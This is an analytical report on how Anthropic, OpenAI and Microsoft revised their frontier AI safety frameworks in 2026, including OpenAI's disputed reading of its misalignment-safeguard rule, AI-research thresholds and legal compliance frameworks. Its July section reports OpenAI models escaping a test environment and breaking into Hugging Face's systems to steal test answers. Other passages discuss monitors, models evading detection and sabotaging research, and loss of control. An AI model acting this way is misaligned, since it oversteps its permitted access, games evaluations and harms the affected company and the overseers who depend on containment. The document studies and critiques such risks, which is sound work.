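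Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in version 3.4, on 8 July, and there are now two ways to meet it:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

The normal rate is now either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help, whichever is faster. As before, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain, so in Anthropic's example a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute would become 81-fold.

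Anthropic also ruled out a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose Larkfield's models do half of its research, but it can no longer buy enough chips. Its progress holds steady, though it would have slowed sharply without the models. Under version 3.4 this doesn't meet the threshold through acceleration, however much the models contribute. Anthropic excludes the case because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may continue. This is reasonable, but the chip shortage could end, and Larkfield would then speed up suddenly with its models already doing half the work. Anthropic admitted in the change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

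In one respect the new text is more cautious than Google's, because it also counts an acceleration that the company only expects.

In version 3.3, in May, the company had also changed the threshold for advanced weapons. A model used to reach it by significantly helping a team with expert support. Now it has to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is probably harder. But the weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas the February text required far greater harm. Anthropic fixed the comparison to a world with the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold won't rise as ordinary tools improve.

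Later versions strengthened some checks on Anthropic and weakened others. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, although Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not yet asked for one. In February, Anthropic promised to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version hid too much. Since July it has promised this to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. It also used to promise comments from "separate internal reviewers" but now promises only to solicit internal feedback. The April change log lists an update on internal feedback, but the note on Anthropic's website that month described only the clarifications on AI research and pausing, and smaller edits for style and clarity.

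### The archive of old goals

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) is a public page that lists the goals the company has completed, altered or abandoned. Each entry includes the original wording, the target date and an explanation of what happened. The page makes the company's record unusually easy to check, since watchdog groups otherwise have to assemble similar information from web archives.

Anthropic's record on its goals is mixed. One goal was to find ways around its own filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic met this goal almost three months early. It compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and drew the other. The system took a day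 or two, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

Another goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", went less well. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. By 1 October 2026, the company aimed to be checking a representative sample of its training data against the constitution and to have thoroughly tested its methods for detecting misaligned models. It retired the goal on 19 October. It had run the data check, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It had tested its detection methods, but "not as extensively as we had intended". A later rerun of the data check also found nothing.

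Stopping the data check is sensible if it was redundant, but it may have found nothing because it was a poor check. The entry doesn't mention planting faulty data to see whether the process would catch it. In the policy, Anthropic says it will strive not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. The shortfall in testing looks closer to lowering a goal for that reason than the abandoned data check does, though Anthropic published the shortfall without being asked.

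Comparing two entries in the archive also shows a smaller revision to the same goal. Anthropic first planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it gives the company more time, because it can now revise the document internally for months before the 90 days begin.

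### Anthropic meets its research threshold

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its roadmap that its systems might automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It declared that it had met the threshold before then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the declaration through the company's stock-market filings. In one filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the next, on 10 November, it reported that it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is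 heading.

This is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic declared that it had crossed its most serious threshold when doing so no longer required a pause, and it based the declaration on a forecast. But it may not have been especially quick. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

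The declaration also required much less of Anthropic than it once would have. Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold required level-4 security, and the company would have had to stop without it. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to pursue its roadmap goals and get an outside review of its Risk Reports. It had expected to finish most of those goals by this point. As of November, it had completed the red-teaming and policy goals and, by its own account, broadly achieved its experimental security projects. Its central records of AI development and its automated attack investigations were not due until January, and it had retired the goal on the constitution.

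Anthropic later chose to slow down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies needed to slow down enough to get through this period safely. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve the next one, and had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in this way.

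## OpenAI reinterprets a cybersecurity safeguard and announces a rewrite (2026)

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework lists safeguards against misalignment for models with that rating. OpenAI said it had meant them only for models that can also work alone for long periods, and that this model could not. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's SB 53. OpenAI had not changed the framework's text, so comparing versions would not have revealed this interpretation. In August OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework, which it does not appear to have published by early December.

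### A new condition without a new text

The disputed rule is in the table of thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the version that dropped persuasion as a risk category. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. For such models, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". A model with these abilities might also escape the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it, and it could do this inside the company before any customer had access.

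OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, reported that the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In the one that simulates attacks on whole networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High capability, so it applied the rating as a precaution. It wrote in the introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

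Most of the safeguards OpenAI then described protect against misuse by customers. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests and checking the identity of people who often use it for risky security work. OpenAI had less to report on misalignment. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only by reviewing that use afterward. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, where the framework requires OpenAI to show that its protections are good enough.

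In a note at the end of that passage, OpenAI explained why it thought it could go ahead. It had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High model used internally needed the misalignment safeguards. It had meant to require them only for models that combine High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI had no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. It promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions of the framework.

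If OpenAI had added those words to the framework, anyone comparing the versions would have seen that the rule now covered fewer models. The note had the same effect, but it appeared several screens into a report on a single model. OpenAI disclosed its reading on the day of release, but someone who reads only the framework will still find a rule that depends on the cybersecurity rating alone.

### The allegation under SB 53

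The Midas Project made its accusation within five days. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that the High rating had triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about whether they do. The case could become the first test of the law.

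The group also argued that OpenAI couldn't definitively show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

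OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said The Midas Project had misread the framework. It also said the model had completed the full testing process without showing long-range autonomy on "proxy evaluations", and that OpenAI's internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework, had confirmed this judgement.

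Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous rather than admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Having read the documents, he said, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had found the missing entry in the 2025 change log, reached the same conclusion. Gallagher was writing for The Midas Project's publication, and OpenAI had subpoenaed both that group and Encode the year before, so some of these critics had reasons to be hostile. But anyone can check their claim against the public text.

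Fortune published Nolan's article on 10 February and revised it the same day, moving OpenAI's denial higher and making clear in the headline that the company disputed the allegation.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action seems to have become public since then. Gallagher complains that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. In this case, OpenAI wrote the rule, read a condition into it, and judged whether the model met that condition.

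### Which reading fits the text?

OpenAI's reading has some support. The phrase it quoted in its note, "in conjunction with", does appear in the row on High cybersecurity capability, but in the column on dangers. OpenAI describes two there. People could use the model to carry out many more cyberattacks, or the model itself, if it also had long-range autonomy, could get past sandboxes and monitoring and so weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. Misalignment safeguards only make sense against the second danger. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it selects safeguards by working out how harm could plausibly come about in a particular deployment. If the harm requires autonomy and the model has none, there is arguably nothing for those safeguards to protect against.

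This is a reasonable account of the rule's purpose, and OpenAI may well have had it in mind in 2025. But two other passages don't fit this account well.

One is the appendix on misaligned models, which the rule refers to. It lists five claims OpenAI can use to show that its protections are good enough, and OpenAI needs to establish at least one for each plausible route to harm. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. This claim makes sense if every High model needs the safeguards and a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement. If the rule applied only to models with long-range autonomy, the claim would be useless, because any model that could satisfy it would already be exempt.

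The difference matters most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is. Suppose Larkfield has a chatbot that is very good at hacking, but no reliable test of how long it can work alone. If Larkfield must show that the chatbot lacks autonomy, it has to find convincing evidence or add other protections. But if the rule applies only once the chatbot has autonomy, Larkfield can go ahead because it has seen no sign of autonomy. This second version of the rule allows more when Larkfield's tests are worse.

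OpenAI's position was close to Larkfield's. It wrote in the system card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. It was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out the capability, but as lacking autonomy because it didn't yet have evidence of it.

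The other awkward passage is in the framework's list of research categories. In the entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Read literally, this covers GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it is autonomous. It would also cover earlier models that were High only in biology, which is a good reason to doubt the literal reading. The entry probably applies only to models in which OpenAI has found long-range autonomy. In that case, it already requires a misalignment report for an autonomous model with High cybersecurity capability, so the cybersecurity rule adds very little under OpenAI's reading. Under The Midas Project's reading, the rule also requires protection from models skilled at hacking when nobody has shown that they are autonomous.

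Neither passage is conclusive, because companies draft frameworks less carefully than legislators draft statutes, and they repeat themselves. Still, The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. The rule doesn't mention the condition at all, so "ambiguous" is a generous description. Zach Stein-Perlman read it in much the same way in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer, describing cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

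OpenAI could have defended itself better by accepting that the rule applied and arguing that the model satisfied it because it lacked autonomy. Its statement to Nolan came close to this. That argument would have depended on evidence, and the evidence in the system card is mixed.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The model solved none of the complex, multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. It also failed the hardest of OpenAI's own scenarios, which involved avoiding detection.

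But OpenAI also wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, it kept an attack going over an unreliable connection, which no earlier model had done reliably. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on difficult security tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the model considerably better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research in short tasks where testers told it to. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested mainly on what the model was unable to do, and Apollo warned that gains like these might weaken safety arguments of that kind.

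None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous inside OpenAI. The company's monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, and Apollo found low rates of covert deception. OpenAI could also have tried to build a case on that evidence, since good behaviour is another of the five claims in the appendix. The complaint is that OpenAI was supposed to make such a case but instead released the model with a note arguing that none was required.

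OpenAI's reason for not editing the rule is unclear. SB 53 would have allowed the change if the company published and justified it. Anthropic had narrowed its insider rule eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt criticised the timing, but he could at least quote the old and new wording. The phrase "recently realized" suggests that OpenAI may have noticed the problem too late. An edit would also have shown that the earlier text meant something else. By calling the note a clarification, OpenAI could maintain that the rule had never covered this model.

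### The same question in July

The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Johnston argued that this was clearly long-range autonomy, which would mean that OpenAI's defence from February no longer worked. He also asked where the safeguards were.

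His question was fair about OpenAI's use of these models in general. The disputed rule may not have covered the test itself, because it applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and a company could argue that running a model in a closed test environment is not deployment. For models rated High, the framework requires security controls during development but ties most other safeguards to deployment. The framework may therefore have required little protection against a High model misbehaving during a test, on either reading of the February rule.

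Several experts thought the models had passed High and reached Critical, the framework's top level, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

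Johnston also thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. But a model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Whether the models did that depends on how new their strategy was and how well defended Hugging Face was, and the framework sets no standard for either.

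### What OpenAI said it would rewrite, and why

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Eleven days later, it announced changes to the framework.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave the Hugging Face breach and the preliminary evidence about Astra as its two reasons. It said that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models improve, and that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The new version would bring together safeguards across training and deployment, and would better reflect what future models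 can do and where they operate. OpenAI was in effect conceding that a framework built largely around release no longer fits models that can do damage before they are released.

OpenAI had already extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and to all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it had not been running on the model that escaped.

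OpenAI wrote in the post that it would "evolve" the framework, but press reports called the change a rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gave the same date and reported that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

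The date is only partly right. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity that Astra was approaching dates from December 2023, apart from a small change of wording. But OpenAI replaced much of the framework in April 2025, when it introduced the disputed rule on misalignment safeguards.

It was also unclear how much the breach influenced the new safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but that the incident had underlined their urgency, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its own post, OpenAI named the incident first. The two statements could both be true if the company had already planned some of the work, but an outsider can't tell how much.

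### Astra reaches Critical before the new version appears

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. It had good reason to expect this, because the framework specifies security practices and example safeguards for High models but mostly requires OpenAI to stop at Critical until it has worked out what the standard should be.

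On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, quoting the 2025 wording of the definition. The post's link to the framework still led to the April 2025 update. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and, in its *Safety overview*, again described the rating as one made under the Preparedness Framework.

It is difficult to judge whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but let some training and testing of Astra continue under stricter security. The framework allowed this work if OpenAI had already specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. If it had not, development was supposed to stop, at least once OpenAI judged the model to be Critical. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI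 specified the safeguards before continuing the work, because the framework doesn't require the company to publish the standard or its adoption date.

OpenAI took a broader view of misalignment this time. It wrote that a model as capable as Astra could cause serious harm through its own unauthorised actions, and that OpenAI had to guard against this during development as well as after release. It no longer mentioned long-range autonomy as a condition. This does not settle the February dispute, because Astra had a higher rating and OpenAI may have assumed the model had that autonomy. But the company now also applied protections against misalignment to customers' use of the model, which goes further than the rule it had declined to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

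No new version of the framework appears to have come out by early December, so the 2025 list of risk domains still stands. It omits persuasion and includes long-range autonomy among the research categories. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from 18 November, may be the nearest thing to a preview of the rewrite. It covers research, internal deployment and external deployment in turn.

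If OpenAI keeps its February promise, the new version will state that misalignment safeguards depend on autonomy as well as hacking ability. Anyone who compares it with the 2025 text could easily assume OpenAI introduced this condition in the rewrite, although the company has been using it since releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

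## Legal compliance documents bring back dropped domains (2026)

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to satisfy regulators in California and the European Union. It covers manipulation, thirteen months after the company dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and it sets tiers for loss of control. Both domains are among the four risks listed in the EU's code of practice, which also shaped new versions of Microsoft's and xAI's frameworks that year. But some of the new domains had no thresholds when they were added. In September The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing three models without publishing the ratings that its new framework describes.

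### The EU's four risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. Independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts had expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement introducing the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

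Companies that sign the chapter have to pay particular attention to four risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other threats to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, so the four are a minimum. METR's sample framework, which draws mainly on the Code, defines them roughly as follows:

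- CBRN: a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making the weapons much easier to get or much more harmful.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by making them much easier to carry out or much more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model that improves AI systems by itself.
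- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The most common domains in companies' own frameworks were biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. The Code has no separate heading for AI research, which appears only as a possible cause of losing control. It has a heading for manipulation, although OpenAI had decided three months earlier that persuasion did not fit its own criteria.

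Signatories to the Code set "systemic risk tiers", which work much like capability thresholds. In their frameworks, they must justify the tiers, outline the safeguards they would need at each one, and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. Every update must come with a version number, a date and a change log that explains how and why the text changed. The Code is stricter on this point than California's SB 53, which requires a justification only for material modifications. A signatory would have had trouble defending a change log like OpenAI's from April 2025, which omitted five changes.

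Outsiders may never see the complete log, though. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company to publish only a "summarised version" of its framework and updates, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It must also notify the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, of the framework, so the office may be able to compare full versions even if The Midas Project has only the summaries.

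The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI published its new document about nine weeks before enforcement began, and xAI's version with the four risks took effect about five weeks before. Google had added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. Google credited its own research for the addition, so the Code's influence on it is plausible but unproven.

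### Microsoft logs two new domains

Microsoft gave the clearest account of why its list grew. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2025, and the company revised it a year later. In the change log, Microsoft describes the revision as an update following the Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law. The first change it lists is the addition of harmful manipulation and loss of control, so the other three domains (CBRN weapons, cyberattack and advanced autonomy) date from the original version.

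Microsoft logged this change, and its entry is far more informative than the "more detail" that OpenAI and Google wrote in their logs when they narrowed promises. But the new domains have much less content than the old ones. For each of the three older domains, Microsoft describes four levels, from low to critical. A model rates high for autonomy, for example, if it can do several days' worth of general human work and recover from complex errors, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. It rates critical if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

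Microsoft gives no levels for loss of control or manipulation. It says it is researching how to test for these risks before release and what level of risk it should accept. It adds that the danger of manipulation often comes from how and where people use a model, and that it prohibits customers from using its services to manipulate others. OpenAI gave much the same defense for removing persuasion from its framework.

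Microsoft promises to score models that reach its in-depth tests as low, medium, high or critical for "each tracked high-risk capability", using the thresholds in an appendix. It can't do that for two of the five capabilities, because the appendix has no thresholds for them. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. That promise covers these two capabilities, but the document has no criterion for when a model's ability to manipulate people becomes such a risk.

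In another log entry, Microsoft writes that it adjusted how often it repeats its in-depth tests to match "emerging industry standards", but does not say whether it now repeats them more or less often. Under the new text, it repeats them when a released model's risk profile changes materially, with no fixed interval. It repeats only a simpler screening test at least every six months. Readers have to obtain the 2025 file to find out whether Microsoft weakened this promise.

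### OpenAI's two frameworks, domain by domain

Microsoft revised its existing framework to fit the new laws, whereas OpenAI wrote a separate one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates this document as its framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU's Code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

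| Risk domain | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research list | Named under CBRN, but absent from the descriptions of the tiers |
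| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Named and defined, no tiers |
| Automated AI research | Tracked, as "AI Self-improvement" | Part of loss of control |
| Long independent action, sandbagging, undermining safeguards | Research list | Part of loss of control, in exploratory tiers |
| Self-replication | Research list | Not named |

The tiers for cyberattack and for biological and chemical weapons are mostly the old thresholds under new names, with tier 2 closely following the wording of High and tier 3 that of Critical. A model reaches tier 3 for weapons if it can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

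Tier 1 has no equivalent in the 2025 framework, from which OpenAI had removed the low and medium levels. It is also very broad. For weapons, it includes both models that are hardly more useful than a search engine and models that lower barriers for experts and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. Readers who used the old scores to follow a model's progress towards High would therefore learn little from a tier 1 rating.

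OpenAI mentions nuclear weapons again but repeats its earlier reasons for not tracking them. It promises to continue its research and consult national security officials, but it sets no level of nuclear or radiological ability that would trigger any action.

### Three tiers for loss of control

The treatment of loss of control changed the most. In the Preparedness Framework, most of the abilities that could lead to it are on the research list and have no thresholds. The new document puts them into three tiers, each combining a level of skill with a level of deceptiveness.

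| Tier | Skill | Deception and control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of expert humans | Shows basic awareness of its situation when prompted, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
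| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI doesn't explain how to rate a model that has the skill for one tier and the deceptiveness for another. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot can do an expert's job for days at a time, but monitors catch it whenever it tries to hide something. It meets half of the description of tier 2. If both halves are necessary, the chatbot stays in tier 1 however skilled it becomes, as long as the monitors work. If skill alone is enough, it belongs in tier 2 or even tier 3, and the words about stealth add nothing. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

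The thresholds for self-improvement became somewhat less precise. The Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold includes a measurable rate of progress, but the new tiers contain no measure of speed.

Self-replication lost its threshold in 2025 and has not regained one. METR's version of the Code's definition includes it among the possible causes of losing control. OpenAI's shorter list omits self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals, but includes self-improvement twice, once as "autonomous" self-improvement. This looks more like hasty editing than a decision. The closest match to the old threshold is a tier 3 example of a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". That model must also outperform the world's leading experts, so a mediocre model that spread across rented servers would not fit the description.

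### Manipulation returns without a threshold

OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that "manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes". The company's 2025 definition of severe harm did not include harm to democracy.

OpenAI's public summary defines harmful manipulation but gives no risk tier for it. The section on tiers has a heading for the risk but no table under it, and OpenAI writes there that "this risk tier" is subject to further research. The fuller framework behind the summary may contain a tier. Under METR's sample framework, the developer sets tiers for each risk it selects, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. OpenAI's public text is incomplete by that standard.

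OpenAI also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from the other three risks but is in the "early stages" of working out how to assess this one. It argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing before release. It held essentially the same position in April 2025, so it seems to have named the domain because regulators expected it to. The 2026 document brings back the domain but not the risk levels and pre-release tests that OpenAI previously used for it.

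Outsiders can still make use of the new wording. OpenAI has to review this framework at least once every twelve months. Its approach was in the early stages in May 2026, so it can reasonably expect someone to ask in 2027 what the approach is.

### A lower bar for harm, but not for models

The two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework's threshold is at least 20 times lower for deaths and at least 100 times lower for financial damage. It includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

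OpenAI took these figures from SB 53 but mentions only deaths, while the Act also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's list of harms is not exhaustive, so injuries may still count, but someone who read only OpenAI's text would think it excluded a chemical attack that blinded 300 people and killed nobody.

Although the new document sets a lower bar for harm, its tiers for weapons and cyberattack hardly differ from the thresholds that OpenAI wrote with larger harms in mind, so the same model would get an equivalent rating under either document. The thresholds should have dropped too, because a model needs less capability to contribute to 60 deaths than to 6,000. The new definition could still affect borderline decisions, since OpenAI considers the scale of possible harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but outsiders can't see whether it does.

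### Three releases without tiers

On 14 September 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for any of the major models it had released since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards had no sections for the four risks and did not mention the tiers. OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and The Midas Project pointed out that this framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

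OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with the law and that it publishes its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

The strength of the allegation depends on what OpenAI promised. In its document, OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers for each risk before accepting the risk that remains after safeguards. It records the results in a model report, which it treats as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. It also says it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches. It does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model, so it could argue that it assigned the tiers internally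 and published the details under different labels.

This would be a fairly good defence for cyberattack. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and tier 3 uses almost the same words, so anyone can convert one rating into the other. The same is true for biological and chemical weapons, but not for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no overall rating for it. Its rating for AI self-improvement covers part of the subject but leaves out whether a model can hide from its monitors, which is half of every tier's description. So the complaint is strongest on loss of control, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and weakest as a general charge about missing numbers.

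OpenAI's answer also fits poorly with its own compliance document. The company may regard the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, but it designated the compliance document as its framework under SB 53, which requires the company to follow it. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could at least argue that a sentence was ambiguous. Here, if it did assign the tiers, it could end most of the argument by publishing them.

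Forlini's article overstated OpenAI's commitments by reporting that they included different safeguards for each tier. The Code calls for a signatory's framework to outline such safeguards, but OpenAI's public summary doesn't include an outline. OpenAI says only that it adapts its safeguards to a model's capability and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. The Preparedness Framework is much more specific and has a rule on halting development at Critical, while the summary has no equivalent rule for tier 3.

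The new document also lacks an equivalent of the rule central to the February dispute, on misalignment safeguards for models with High cybersecurity capability. If the same dispute arose now, critics would first have to show that SB 53 still applies to the Preparedness Framework. They could point out that OpenAI describes its practices as the two documents taken together, but that would be harder to argue than their case in February.

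Three weeks before the allegation, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen an act the company had originally opposed.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary promises five months before OpenAI did. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan.

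Anthropic said in its announcement that the document covered cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. According to Anthropic, the document also described its tiers for these risks, its approach to safeguards, and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and reflect what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

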